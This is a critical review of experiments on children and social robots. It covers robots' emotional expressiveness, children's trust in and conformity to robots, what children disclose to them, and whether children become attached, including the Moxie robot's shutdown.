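Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Emotional Expression in Robot-Child Interaction*, gave a NAO robot something like a mood, made up of two numbers, valence and arousal, each between −1 and +1. An event in the game moved both numbers halfway towards a target, such as 0.9 for valence and 0.8 for arousal after a happy event. Between events, the robot's mood followed the child's, but the robot compensated if the child became too sad or too excited. An experimenter in the room judged the child's mood by eye. As the robot's arousal rose, its voice became louder, higher and faster.

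Eighteen Dutch children, about nine years old, played a ten-minute quiz with this robot and another quiz with a NAO that only swayed and moved its arms slightly. The researchers counted smiles, laughs, bounces, sighs and similar reactions on video, giving stronger ones double weight and subtracting negative ones. The average score was 29.2 with the emotional robot and 24.9 with the other, a modest but statistically significant difference. On questionnaires about fun, acceptance, empathy, trust and emotion, both robots scored very high and did not differ significantly.

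Tielman and colleagues conclude that children enjoyed the emotional robot more. That goes further than their evidence, since people tend to return a smile or a cheer whether or not they are having a better time. The scoring is also weak, because one experimenter did nearly all of it and could presumably tell which robot was which, and a second person checked the scores for only two children. Because the emotional robot gestured, changed its voice and adapted to the child, nobody can tell which of these drew the extra smiles.

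Of the 13 children who mentioned emotion as a reason for their choice, 10 preferred the emotional robot overall. One girl said, "She showed her feelings and because of this I felt a stronger friendship". But nine children chose a robot because it was easier to understand, and eight of them preferred the unemotional one. The changes in pitch meant to convey feeling had made the speech harder to follow. An actress voiced Tega, which prevented this problem, and synthetic voices have improved so much since 2014 that newer robots may not have it either.

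An expressive face may also put some children off. In *The effects of robot facial emotional expressions and gender on child-robot interaction* (Cameron, Millings and colleagues, 2018), 59 children visiting a museum, aged seven and a half on average, played Simon Says with Zeno, a humanoid robot with a flexible rubber face. Zeno gave everyone the same spoken feedback. On the first day it also looked happy when a child got a turn right and disappointed when the child got it wrong, and on the second day its face stayed neutral.

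Across all the children, Zeno's expressions had no significant effect on how happy they looked, how close they stood or how much they said they enjoyed the game. But boys and girls reacted differently. Software that reads facial expressions rated the boys' happiness at 16.7% of full intensity with the expressive robot and 3.9% with the neutral one, while the girls' happiness did not differ significantly. Girls reported less enjoyment with the expressive robot, 3.2 out of 4 against 3.7. Cameron and colleagues suggest that an expressive face may have made the girls feel more self-conscious in front of an audience. They also suggest that it made Zeno seem more like a real boy, at an age when children prefer playmates of their own sex.

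Either could be true, but the comparison is weak. The children who met the expressive Zeno were on average more than two years older than the others, because the researchers assigned children by day rather than at random. Adjusting for age did not change the main results, but no adjustment can account for every other difference between two days at a museum. The result for girls is based on 23 children, so it is weak evidence that expressive robots put girls off, but it is a good reason for later studies to report results for boys and girls separately.

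At the museum, children with the neutral robot spent longer looking at the experimenters than children with the expressive one (a median of 5.7 seconds against 1.8), perhaps because they wanted the feedback missing from Zeno's face. This smaller result resembles that of the necklace study.

### Playing chess against a face

Researchers in Lisbon tested how useful a robot's facial expressions are as feedback, using iCat, a Philips robot with a movable cartoon cat's face. In *iCat* (Leite, Martinho and colleagues, 2008), the robot played chess. After each of its opponent's moves, a program compared iCat's position with what it had predicted from earlier moves and chose one of nine emotional reactions. If the opponent blundered more badly than predicted, iCat looked excited.

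Nine people aged 7 to 31 each played three chess problems. The robot iCat's face matched the game in one, reacted at random in another and showed no emotion in the third. The players' judgements of who was winning correlated with the chess program's at 0.93 when the face matched the game, 0.68 when it was neutral and 0.49 when it was random. A misleading face may therefore be worse than a blank one. But the researchers also asked players what iCat's face suggested, so players could have copied their own answers from the robot. The experiment had too few players, of too wide a range of ages, to show how well the face works for children.

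Later versions of iCat reacted to the child as well as the game. *Modelling Empathic Behaviour in a Robotic Game Companion for Children* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2012) found that this empathic behaviour improved how children saw the robot, but warned that poorly chosen behaviour could have the opposite effect. *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) examined whether the benefit lasts. Sixteen Portuguese children aged eight and nine played against iCat once a week for five weeks. The robot estimated from the child's face and the state of the game whether the child felt good or bad. If the child seemed unhappy, it might offer encouragement or advice, or deliberately play a bad move.

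Children rated iCat about as engaging and helpful in the fifth week as in the first, and their sense of being with someone also stayed about the same. Several such ratings had fallen in an earlier study, where iCat reacted only to how it was doing in the game. This is the only evidence here that responding to a child's feelings might slow the novelty effect, and it is weak because the study had no control group. The new iCat also greeted children by name and remembered who had won last time, which might have kept them interested without any empathy.

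Leite and colleagues take the overlapping error margins of the first and last ratings as strong evidence that nothing changed. But with only 16 children, the margins are so wide that they could overlap even if the ratings had really declined. The ratings were also suspiciously high. All 16 children gave the top score to "I can count on iCat". On every item about support, they rated the robot higher than a sample of American children, mostly some years older, had rated their own peers. The researchers point out that children like to please adults, particularly at school.

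The interviews show more clearly which displays failed. Children liked praise best, followed by encouragement, advice and then practical help. The deliberate bad moves tended to look like mistakes. One child said, "He let me capture his Queen, and I didn't understand why!" Seven of the 16 named iCat's joke about being lucky in love and unlucky in chess as the strangest thing it did. Kind behaviour is unlikely to have much effect if the child doesn't recognise it as kind.

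In an experiment by Martin Saerbeck's group, summarised by Leite and colleagues, children were more motivated and scored higher on a language test when iCat taught them the same lesson in a more supportive way. A supportive manner includes more than emotional expression, so good teaching probably explains the result as much as iCat's facial expressions do.

### Characters on a screen

A robot's body could make its emotions more effective. The same Lisbon group could test this because iCat also existed as an animation. In *iCat, the chess player* (2008), Pereira, Martinho and colleagues had nine people play against the robot and nine against the animated version on a 17-inch screen. Both groups used a real chessboard, and the two iCats looked and behaved alike. The players enjoyed the robot more. They rated it higher for feedback, immersion and social interaction, but not significantly higher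 for challenge or concentration.

Only five of the 18 players in the chess study were children, so van Straten and colleagues' review is a better guide to whether children prefer physical robots. Pereira and colleagues also cite an experiment with another emotional character, eMuu, in which having a physical body made no significant difference to enjoyment. Both iCats in the chess study were expressive, so it didn't test whether emotion works better in a robot than on a screen. Testing that would require four groups, with expressive and neutral versions of both the robot and the on-screen character.

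Research on how children learn from virtual characters has focused more on children's closeness to the characters than on the characters' expressiveness. Sandra Calvert of Georgetown University and her colleagues gave some toddlers an interactive toy character that used the child's name and favourite things. A few months later, the toddlers watched a video of the character putting cups in order of size. Those who had been given the personalised toy learned the task better than those who had not, and toddlers who had become more nurturing towards the toy tended to learn more.

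In 2020, Calvert's group reported on experiments in which 217 children, about five years old on average, played a maths game with an on-screen character. Children who felt closer to the character, and those who talked to it more about the maths, answered faster and more accurately. In one of the experiments, children also did better on a later task with real objects if the character's replies had fitted what they said.

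The comparison between toddlers with and without the toy is good evidence that a familiar, personalised character can help a child learn. The link between closeness and learning is weaker evidence, because a child who is fond of a character may also pay more attention to it or may have watched it teach before. None of these experiments varied how much emotion the character showed. Expressiveness could still help indirectly, by making a child feel closer to the character. But neither Tega's lively voice nor NAO's moods made children rate the robot significantly higher, so it remains unproven that expressiveness makes children feel closer to a character.

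### What small experiments can settle

The Tega study had only about 22 children in each group, so it would probably have missed even a medium-sized benefit. An expressive voice may therefore still help children learn words.

Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. With groups of this size, a difference must reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, every experiment that reported a significant benefit would overstate it at least twofold. The large differences in children's retellings and in the boys' smiles may well shrink in repeat experiments with more children.

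Testing more children would not solve every problem with these studies. When nearly every child gives both robots the top score, a questionnaire can't distinguish between them however many children fill it in, which is why Tielman and colleagues turned to video. Reviewers have pooled trials of social and emotional skills, but these experiments are hard to pool because they differ so much. One team changed a face, another a voice and a third a whole system of moods, and they measured outcomes as different as smiles and remembered phrases.

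The necklace task would be easy to improve. A third group of children could work with a robot that shows no emotion and signals approval and disapproval with coloured lights, and each child could explain at the end why they had changed a bead. If children gave up their beads as readily for a red light as for a sad face, the robot's sadness would not explain why they did so.

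## Do children trust these agents, and does warmth make them trust more?

Children believe much of what robots tell them (epistemic trust), and many say they would tell a robot a secret (social trust). Children think a robot is nicer if they hear that it has feelings, but from about age seven and a half they are more likely to believe a robot that can think. There is little evidence that children confide more in a warmer robot.

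### A robot that thinks and a robot that feels

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi compared thinking with feeling in three studies of 287 American children aged six to nine. They showed the children pictures of NAO robots, identical except for colour, and described what each could do. The "Mind" robot could work things out, remember, make choices and talk. The "Heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving and knew what was nice and what was mean. The "Body" robot could feel hungry, tired, sick or in pain, and a fourth robot could do none of these things. The children never met the robots, so the studies tested the effect of believing that a robot has feelings, which may differ from the effect of a smile or a kind voice.

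In the first study, 95 children rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). They rated the Heart robot nicest, at 2.55, compared with 2.32 for Mind and 2.21 for Body. But the researchers did not tell the children what each robot couldn't do, so a child could assume the Heart robot was clever too. In the second study, with 96 children, the researchers told them what each robot lacked and checked that they had understood.

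| Question (second study, 0–3) | No abilities | Mind | Heart | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How nice is it? | 1.56 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 |
| Would you want to be its friend? | 1.27 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 0.99 | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| How smart is it? | 0.79 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 |

Children again rated the Heart robot nicest, but they were about a third of a standard deviation keener to learn from the Mind robot. They wanted to befriend the two robots about equally. The word "nice" in the Heart robot's description may have raised its niceness score, but children gave similar ratings whether they were asked about niceness straight after the description or later.

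The third study, with another 96 children, tested whether these opinions affected which robot the children believed. It used the selective-trust method, in which two informants contradict each other and the child must choose between them. Half of the children saw unfamiliar objects that the Heart robot and the Mind robot called by different names, such as "modi" and "toma", and the experimenter asked what each object was called. From the age of seven and a half, children sided with the Mind robot at least 63% of the time. Younger children had no clear preference. Because the method forces a choice, it measures which robot a child trusts more but not how much the child trusts either one.

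The other 48 children heard that the robots had given stickers, toys and cookies to children who had none, and chose which robot's donation they would copy. They chose Mind and Heart about equally at every age. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't tell the children how much any robot had given, so they couldn't judge which was more generous. Copying a donation is also different from relying on someone's goodwill, so the study is much better evidence about epistemic trust than about social trust.

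Children chose between the Heart and Body robots almost at random in both tasks, so they apparently found a robot with feelings no more credible than one that could get hungry. But the third study returned to the first study's vaguer descriptions, so some children may have assumed that the Heart robot could also think. That would make the Mind robot's advantage look smaller than it is.

Designers of social robots and AI toys usually want them to seem both clever and caring, but no robot in these studies had both a mind and feelings. The studies therefore can't show whether feelings would make a clever robot more believable. Children were keener to learn from a robot with feelings than from one with no abilities at all, although in the first study this difference had disappeared by the age of nine and a half.

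### Attention and accuracy

Preschoolers may judge a robot by how it behaves in conversation. Breazeal, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Young children treat robots as informants*, introduced 17 children aged three to five to two furry robots called DragonBots. An operator made one robot look at whoever was speaking. The other robot moved about as often, but at random times, and looked around at random unless it was talking. Each robot described its favourite animal. The experimenter then showed the child an unfamiliar animal, let the child choose which robot to ask about it, and had the robots give it different names.

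MIT Media Lab's *Learning with Social Robots* found that children asked and believed the attentive robot more often. Attentiveness can seem warm, but it is also a sign of competence, since a robot that looks away may not know which animal the child means. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It also included only 17 children, with one unknown animal each, so it gives only a rough idea of how strong the preference is.

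Children also trust a robot more when it has been accurate, much as they do with people. Li Xiaoqian and colleagues had 120 Singaporean children aged three to five watch a robot or a human adult name familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans*, children then accepted new words from an accurate robot about as readily as from an accurate human. The younger children were more forgiving of an inaccurate human than of an inaccurate robot, but the older ones were not.

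In a Concordia University experiment described in The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?*, five-year-olds preferred learning from a competent NAO robot to learning from an incompetent woman, while three-year-olds had no preference. This suggests that by about five, children care more about whether a source is right than whether it is human.

In *Shall I Trust You?*, Cinzia Di Dio and her colleagues tested whether children would trust a robot again after it had guessed wrong. In Milan, 94 children aged three, five, seven and nine played a guessing game with a NAO robot and, on another day, with an adult. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes, the partner guessed where it was, and then the child guessed. The partner was right at first, then wrong, then right again. The first and last phases ended when the child had followed the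 partner's guess three times in a row, and the middle phase ended when the child had gone against it three times in a row. No phase lasted more than ten rounds.

Children trusted NAO and the adult about equally. After either partner had been wrong, children were slower to follow it again, and trust scores were about 1.2 points lower in the last phase than in the first, on a scale from 0 to 8. The researchers also report that, after adjusting for how well children understood false beliefs, three-year-olds trusted the adult more and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more. The claim about three-year-olds is doubtful because the difference was 1.04 points with a standard error of 0.67, which is not significant by the usual test.

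The game is also an odd measure of trust, because the partner could not see where the doll was either. Children who understood that other people can have false beliefs followed their partner less, which was sensible. This suggests that some of the "trust" was just a habit of copying a partner who had guessed correctly by luck.

The researchers measured attachment by showing children pictures of a child separated from family and asking how the pictured child felt and what that child would do. Among the three-year-olds, those who sounded more self-confident about separation also trusted the adult more, with a correlation of 0.61 in the first phase and 0.75 when the adult began to guess wrong. But there were only 17 three-year-olds, and the researchers calculated 120 correlations. Eight of the 60 for the adult were statistically significant and only one of the 60 for the robot, when about three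 in each set would be expected by chance.

There is some evidence that a young child's relationships with caregivers affect her trust in a new adult, but almost none that they affect her trust in a robot. Di Dio and her colleagues suggest that a robot might therefore help children who find it hard to trust people. This idea is worth testing, but none of the children in the study had known social difficulties.

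### Following a robot's wrong answer

Epistemic trust is a problem when the robot is wrong. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted a test that psychologist Solomon Asch developed in the 1950s, in which a participant compares the lengths of lines after everyone else in the group has given the same, plainly wrong answer. Adults often went along with other people but not with a group of robots. Children aged seven to nine went along with the robots. They answered 87% of the questions correctly when alone but 75% with the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

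These children may not have believed the robots. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat someone's answer as evidence, from normative influence, where they go along to fit in. The right answers were easy to see, so normative influence is the more likely explanation. That is still a concern because, as Vollmer and colleagues warn, people could misuse such influence over children. But a child who gives in to a group of robots about the length of a line might not believe one robot on its own about anything else.

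A newer experiment comes closer to testing belief. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, had 22 secondary students solve a geometry problem with Furhat, a robot with a human-like face. All the students had worked out evidence for the correct solution, but the robot proposed a wrong one and argued for it. Three students agreed with the robot immediately, 11 agreed after a debate, and eight never agreed. The researchers deliberately avoided other persuasive tactics, such as making the robot likeable or authoritative.

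The robot persuaded 14 of 22 students without much warmth. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that its neutral wording, tone and face may even have made the bad argument seem more objective, but they couldn't test this hypothesis because every student met the same robot. The experiment also had no human tutor making the same argument, and students might have believed a confident person just as readily. The researchers recommend that robots signal when they are unsure, which might make their errors less persuasive.

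### Why the reviews find no clear effect

Stower and colleagues combined 52 results from 20 studies of children and robots to test whether more human-like features raise trust. Their "competency trust" is close to epistemic trust, though it also covers whether a child finds the robot helpful. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, so the figures can be read much like Hedges' g. A positive number means the more human-like condition scored higher.

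| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Social trust | +0.18 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Competency trust, analysed alone | +0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |
| Competency trust, analysed together with social trust | −0.26 | −0.45 to −0.07 |
| Liking, analysed together with social trust | −0.54 | −1.00 to −0.09 |

The effect on competency trust is positive or negative depending on the statistical model, and only the negative effect is statistically significant. Stower and colleagues suggest that a human-like robot may raise expectations that it then fails to meet. That could be true, but the result is weak support for it because it reverses when the data are analysed differently.

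The "human-like" category also mixes robots that behaved more socially with robots that made mistakes, which were included because adults in earlier research had found such robots more human. In some studies, the "more human-like" condition was a human being. An average over all of these can't show whether warmth affects trust. The most relevant results are those about a robot's behaviour, but there were only eight of them out of 52. In these, more social behaviour went with slightly higher social trust (+0.25, not significant) and lower competency trust (−0.31, significant only in the joint analysis).

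Most of the studies were also far too small. Stower and colleagues calculated that a typical study of social trust had an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the average size. A study comparing two groups would need 491 children in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Studies this small can be expected to produce contradictory results even if warmth has the same modest effect in all of them.

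Some of the contradictions come from how researchers summarise one another's work. Tielman's team found no significant difference in trust between its two robots, but Stower and colleagues say children trusted the team's emotional NAO less. They contrast it with Breazeal's attentive robot, which children trusted more. In *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!*, Calvo-Barajas, Elgarf and colleagues (2021) repeat the claim about the NAO.

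One experiment shows how much findings about trust depend on the way researchers measure it. Children aged seven to nine in Lisbon searched a virtual spaceship for a key with EMYS, a robotic head that can make facial expressions. In one version, the ship was about to explode and the robot said it was scared. In the other, a gift was waiting and the robot said it was excited. Sixty-one children provided usable data. They liked the scared robot more but did not trust it significantly more. Children who found the robot more likeable and competent said they trusted it more, yet they followed its suggestions less.

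Liking therefore went with higher trust on the questionnaire, but with lower trust when trust was measured by how often children clicked as the robot suggested. Some of the robot's suggestions were wrong, so ignoring them was not always a sign of distrust. The game also differed between the two versions, and children may have come to like the scared robot because they were in danger together.

Children's reports of their own behaviour can be wrong too. In *Who will you imitate?*, a school study of an imitation game with NAO, children said they had copied the robot more than video recordings showed. The researchers suspect the children gave the answer they thought was right.

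Research on robot users in general is somewhat more favourable to expressive robots. The meta-analyses by Xu et al. (2023), which do not focus on children, found that social cues had small overall effects on trust and on the sense of being with someone, but that facial expressions and movement had medium to large effects.

### Telling a robot a secret

Whether children confide in robots matters because a child who has been bullied or abused may be afraid to tell an adult, and a robot might seem less likely to judge her or get her into trouble. In a study by Fior and colleagues, cited in *Robot-Mediated Interviews*, 86% of children thought a robot could be their friend, but only 46% said they would share a secret with it. Children who say they would share a secret might not do so, and their answers don't show that they would tell a robot anything they wouldn't tell an adult.

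Stower and colleagues pooled five studies that compared how much children aged four to twelve disclosed to a robot and to an adult asking similar questions. In one, Cindy Bethel's group interviewed 60 children about bullying. Researchers usually measured disclosure by counting words or pieces of information, or by recording whether a child gave away a secret. On average, children disclosed slightly more to the human, by 0.14 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.38, so there may be no difference, but a large average advantage for the robot is ruled out.

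Yet in the two available results, children liked the robots much more than the humans, by about one standard deviation. If liking were enough to make children confide, the robots should have done better. Perhaps a few children do tell a robot something important while the others just chat, and counting words would not reveal this. Without an independent record of what happened, an interviewer also can't know what a child is holding back.

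The most widely reported evidence on robots is a University of Cambridge study, *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (Abbasi et al., 2022). In it, 28 children aged 8 to 13 spent about 45 minutes with a NAO robot, which asked them questions from a short mood questionnaire and a longer one about anxiety and depression. The children and their parents had already completed the longer questionnaire online. The researchers then divided the children into three groups by their scores on the mood questionnaire.

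The children with the worst mood scores gave more negative answers to the robot than they had online, and those with the best scores gave more positive ones. The researchers concluded that the robot was the most effective of the three methods at identifying possible problems. The university also reported that some children told the robot things they had not shared in person or online.

This conclusion is too strong because the robot also gave the mood questionnaire. The researchers therefore grouped the children by their answers to the robot, then found that the group reporting the lowest mood also gave more negative answers on the robot's other questionnaire. A child who happened to feel low that day would score worse on both of the robot's questionnaires than on the earlier online one, even if she was equally honest every time. A fairer test would group the children by a measure that did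 not involve the robot, such as a clinician's assessment.

The study also had no human interviewer, so children may have answered differently because they were being spoken to, by a human or a robot, instead of being left with a form. The study is a good reason to test robots as a screening tool, but it does not show that children tell robots what they would hide from a trained adult.

*A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions with a Social Robot* (2024), by the same group, better tests whether the novelty wears off. Forty children of the same ages talked to NAO online three times, at least a week apart, and their opinion of it stayed the same or improved. That is encouraging for regular check-ups, but this study did not compare the robot with a human interviewer either.

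Few of these studies varied how warm the robot was. Mike Ligthart's group came close with an experiment in which a self-operating NAO robot interviewed Dutch children aged 8 to 11. According to Stower and colleagues, the children were less intimate with an energetic robot than with a calmer one. Energy is not the same as warmth, but the result suggests that a livelier robot won't necessarily draw more out of a child. Good listeners are often quiet, and responsiveness, which van Straten and colleagues linked to closeness, may matter more than cheerfulness. Teenagers who confide in chatbots are a different case, because they choose when to talk and what about.

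In all five comparisons between a robot and a human interviewer, a hidden person operated the robot. A child who told the robot a secret was therefore also telling an adult, usually without knowing it. If the child described being hurt at home, the operator might have to report it.

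## Do children become attached to robots and characters?

Children readily grow fond of robots and characters, and some stay fond of them for years. Attachment in Bowlby and Ainsworth's sense also requires that the child seek the figure's nearness, become distressed at separation, and use the figure as a secure base and a safe haven. Studies that followed children and robots for weeks or years have found hints of some of these behaviours, but none tested for all four. Policy writers have also paid the subject little attention. According to the think tank Brookings, the Digital Wellness Lab reviewed more than 30 reports and policy papers on children and AI, and only 5.26% (presumably 2 out of 38) looked at how AI affects relationships and attachment.

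### What a closeness score measures

Most researchers measure closeness rather than attachment. In one common task, a child looks at pairs of circles that overlap more and more, and picks the pair that best shows her and the robot. A high score means little by itself, because some children would pick the most overlapping pair for almost anyone. *Measuring Children's Long-Term Relationships* therefore includes a pet or favourite toy for comparison. It also includes an interview about friendship, with questions on secrets, help and wanting company. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) piloted two other tests with children aged four to seven, and point out that few validated tests exist for this age.

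None of these measures shows whom a child goes to when she is frightened. In surveys of parasocial relationships, parents report that characters comfort their children, which is closer to one of the four markers of attachment. But a cartoon may calm a tired child without the child being attached to it, just as a warm bath can.

Some reviewers use "attachment" to mean closeness. In *Exploring Emotional Connections*, Mitchell and Jeon reviewed 30 studies of attachment between people and robots. Only nine involved children, and 16 lasted a day or less. In one of the nine, *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, 86 children aged three to eight met a robot once. Mitchell and Jeon write that the robot's adapted speech and its story about itself improved "attachment scores". But the study measured closeness, acceptance and generosity, using the circles task,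 a picture-sorting task, and tests of whether a child would share a sticker with the robot or choose it a suitable goodbye gift.

In Ainsworth's Strange Situation, psychologists can detect an infant's existing attachment in a single session by watching how the infant reacts when a caregiver leaves the room and comes back. A child who has just met a robot hasn't had the months that infant had to form a bond, and researchers normally don't frighten her to see where she goes for comfort. If she protests when the robot leaves, she may only want to keep playing.

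In 60 of the 86 studies that van Straten and colleagues reviewed, researchers observed children at only one point in time, so the review mostly describes how closeness begins. Children tended to feel closer to a robot that responded to them, expressed emotions in the conversation, or played a younger and less capable creature. A robot that told the child something personal also tended to increase closeness, though less consistently. A lack of expressiveness seemed to hinder closeness, but making an already expressive robot more or less expressive made no further difference. This fits the experiments in which children smiled more at livelier robots but did not rate them higher.

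Van Straten and colleagues reviewed 86 studies but cite only a few for the items on this list: two for the link between responsiveness and closeness, the same two plus one more for emotional interaction, and six for the robot's role. They did not calculate the size of these effects. They also found that children felt closer to robots than to objects, but less close than to people. Children enjoyed playing with a robot more than playing alone, but less than playing with a friend.

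The finding about the robot's role also makes it harder to call this closeness attachment. An attached child expects to be looked after, but a child who feels close to a robot because it is small and needs help is looking after the robot.

### After the novelty fades

Only studies lasting weeks or months can show whether children still feel close to a robot or character after the novelty wears off, and such studies are rare for the youngest children. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review of 29 studies of robots with infants and toddlers, found only one that observed children over a long period.

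Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007), in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, put the humanoid robot QRIO in a San Diego nursery with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months for 45 sessions of about 50 minutes over five months. QRIO ran mostly by itself, with a hint from an operator about every two minutes. The toddlers could leave for other play areas at any time. Five students who did not know the purpose of the study watched videos of 15 sessions and turned a dial to rate the quality of the interaction.

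The ratings rose over the first 27 sessions, partly because QRIO started giggling in the eleventh whenever a child touched its head. The researchers then made the robot predictable for 15 sessions, in some of which it danced to the same song 20 times, and the ratings dropped sharply. They recovered when QRIO got its full range of behaviour back for the last three sessions. This suggests that the toddlers were bored by the repetition and not by the robot, although *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) cites the experiment as one in which interest simply declined. But the recovery was measured over only three sessions, and the old behaviour may have seemed new again after weeks of the same dance.

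By the end, the toddlers hugged QRIO more than a toy robot that looked like it, and they never hugged the teddy bear in the room. When QRIO's battery ran low and it lay down, they put a blanket over it and said "night-night." Tanaka and colleagues conclude that the children had bonded with QRIO and treated it more as a peer than as a toy. Part of their evidence is that the toddlers gradually came to touch QRIO mostly on the arms and hands, as they touched one another. But the researchers measured how the toddlers touched one another only in the last two sessions, and the percentages they report could come from as few as 17 deliberate touches. The toddlers may also have been learning to touch everybody differently, since children that age change a great deal in five months.

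The toddlers sought QRIO out when they could have played elsewhere, which is some evidence of the first marker. The researchers did not test whether an upset toddler went to the robot or to a teacher, whether toddlers explored more boldly with it nearby, or how they reacted when it was gone for good. Some cried when QRIO fell over, but after a month they were helping it up instead, which looks more like concern for the robot than a need for it.

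In Japanese schools, robots held children's interest better in a second, longer trial than in the first. In the first trial, most children had tired of the English-speaking robot after a week. Kanda and his colleagues later placed Robovie in a classroom for two months. It kept interacting with many of the children and "seemed to have established friendly relationships with them". In Zhao and McEwen's account of a nine-week trial by Kanda's group, apparently the same one, play became less frequent, and by the eighth week the children treated the robot as an ordinary member of the class. They also made an information board about its character. Children who felt they could be friends with Robovie kept coming back, while those who saw it more as a machine lost interest. Feeling that the robot could be a friend may have kept children interested, or children who were still having fun may have been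 more willing to call it a friend.

Kanda, Nishio and colleagues report in *Interactive Humanoid Robots and Androids in Children's Lives* that a robot in an elementary school affected children's feelings and even their friendships. All of this is evidence that children liked the robots and gave them a social place in the class. But a child can miss a robot, as they might miss a classmate who moves away, without having depended on it for comfort.

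Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, followed 17 children aged four to six at two Boston-area preschools. Each child swapped stories with DragonBot, a furry robot controlled by an operator, in eight sessions over two months. In interviews, 87.5% said the robot was their friend. The researchers measured rapport by how closely a child's use of small words such as "the" and "but" matched the robot's. Children who matched it closely in the first four sessions also tended to do so in the last four (a correlation of 0.80), and the average level of matching hardly changed.

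Kory-Westlund and Breazeal take this as a sign that rapport was stable. But psychologists developed the measure mainly with adults, so it may instead show that each child has a steady way of talking. The children also did not choose when to see the robot, so the fact that they kept seeing it is not evidence that they sought it out. Tanaka and colleagues mention a "10-hour barrier", the total time within which people typically lose interest in a commercial robot. Their toddlers had QRIO in the room for well over 30 hours, while the Boston children's eight sessions of 10 to 15 minutes added up to two hours at most.

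### Four years with a reading robot

Zhao and McEwen followed families for much longer. In 2021, 20 Toronto-area families with children aged three to six took part in a six-month study of Luka, a tabletop robot that they had recently bought. Luka reads picture books aloud and has expressive eyes on a screen. When the researchers interviewed 19 of the families again in 2025, 18 still had the robot, although its lessons were now much too easy for the children. Use had fallen sharply after the first year and then settled at a low level.

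Keeping a robot is weak evidence of attachment to it. Many parents valued Luka as a souvenir of the years when their child learned to read, and one said throwing it out would feel wrong, like throwing away a gift. The interviewers also asked directly about feelings for the robot, which may have encouraged warm answers. Even so, eight of the children said it was like a friend or part of the family. Ten suggested it had feelings or got lonely, though usually with an embarrassed laugh.

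A few of the stories describe stronger feelings. An eight-year-old who was afraid of the dark took Luka to her room to tell a story or play soft music, because it made her feel that someone was there. This is the closest these studies come to showing a child using a robot as a safe haven, something to turn to when afraid, but the interviews can't rule out that an audiobook would have helped her just as much. In another family, Luka's battery ran out and a nine-year-old boy cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" He calmed down when it restarted.

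The boy was clearly upset, as much about what had happened to Luka as about being without it. Zhao and McEwen had prepared for children to become distressed at the thought of parting with the robot but saw no acute distress, though one child became tearful remembering how much they had once loved it. The interviews did not test whether Luka ever served as a secure base.

### When Moxie's maker closed

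Separation is the hardest marker to test, because researchers could hardly justify letting a child grow attached to a robot and then taking it away to see how she copes. Something close to this happened in December 2024, when Embodied, the American company behind the robot Moxie, announced that it was closing after its lead investor pulled out. Moxie was made for children aged 5 to 10. It had an animated face and could chat freely with them about their interests and feelings, using AI that ran on remote servers. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days, and would not refund the $799 price.

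The evidence of how children reacted is anecdotal. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes videos of children crying as their parents tried to explain why Moxie would no longer talk to them. AppleInsider carried a social media post about a father who had to tell his daughter, along with the comment, "To a kid this feels like a death of a family member." Aftermath reported that adults also cried on camera and that the company had provided a letter to help parents break the news.

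We can't tell from this how many children were upset. For *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram for videos about the shutdown and had 11 left after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families. Parents are more likely to film a sobbing child than one who isn't upset, so the videos almost certainly exaggerate how common the distress was.

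Yang and colleagues then chose four clips that showed distress and played them to 72 American adults. The adults most often held the company responsible, and they were almost evenly split on whether the service should continue. The researchers also state that losing a companion is far more traumatic for children than for adults, but they did not survey any of the affected children or compare children with adults.

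The tears are consistent with separation distress, but a child may also cry because a parent has just told her that her friend is dying. Many of these children were crying before the robot stopped working. To show that they were attached to Moxie, researchers would have needed evidence that the children had turned to it for comfort in the past and that they kept missing it. Even intense distress would not be enough if it passed within a few days.

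In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) concluded from Embodied's messages and owners' online reactions that parents had to manage the goodbye largely by themselves. The company offered a project called OpenMoxie as a remedy, but Yang and colleagues say it was too technical for many families and came too late. Most families with Luka, by contrast, let their children outgrow the robot gradually and kept it on a shelf. The sudden ending may have caused much of the distress over Moxie, though Moxie also held far richer conversations than Luka.

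### Weak attachment or unusually strong attachment?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Rabb, Law and colleagues, describes two older positions. Emily Collins and her colleagues wanted to reserve "attachment" for relationships with all four markers, and thought no robot of the time could qualify. Many robot researchers instead used a looser definition from the designer Donald Norman, who treated attachment as the sum of a person's emotional experiences with a thing, which means people can be attached to objects such as a coffee mug.

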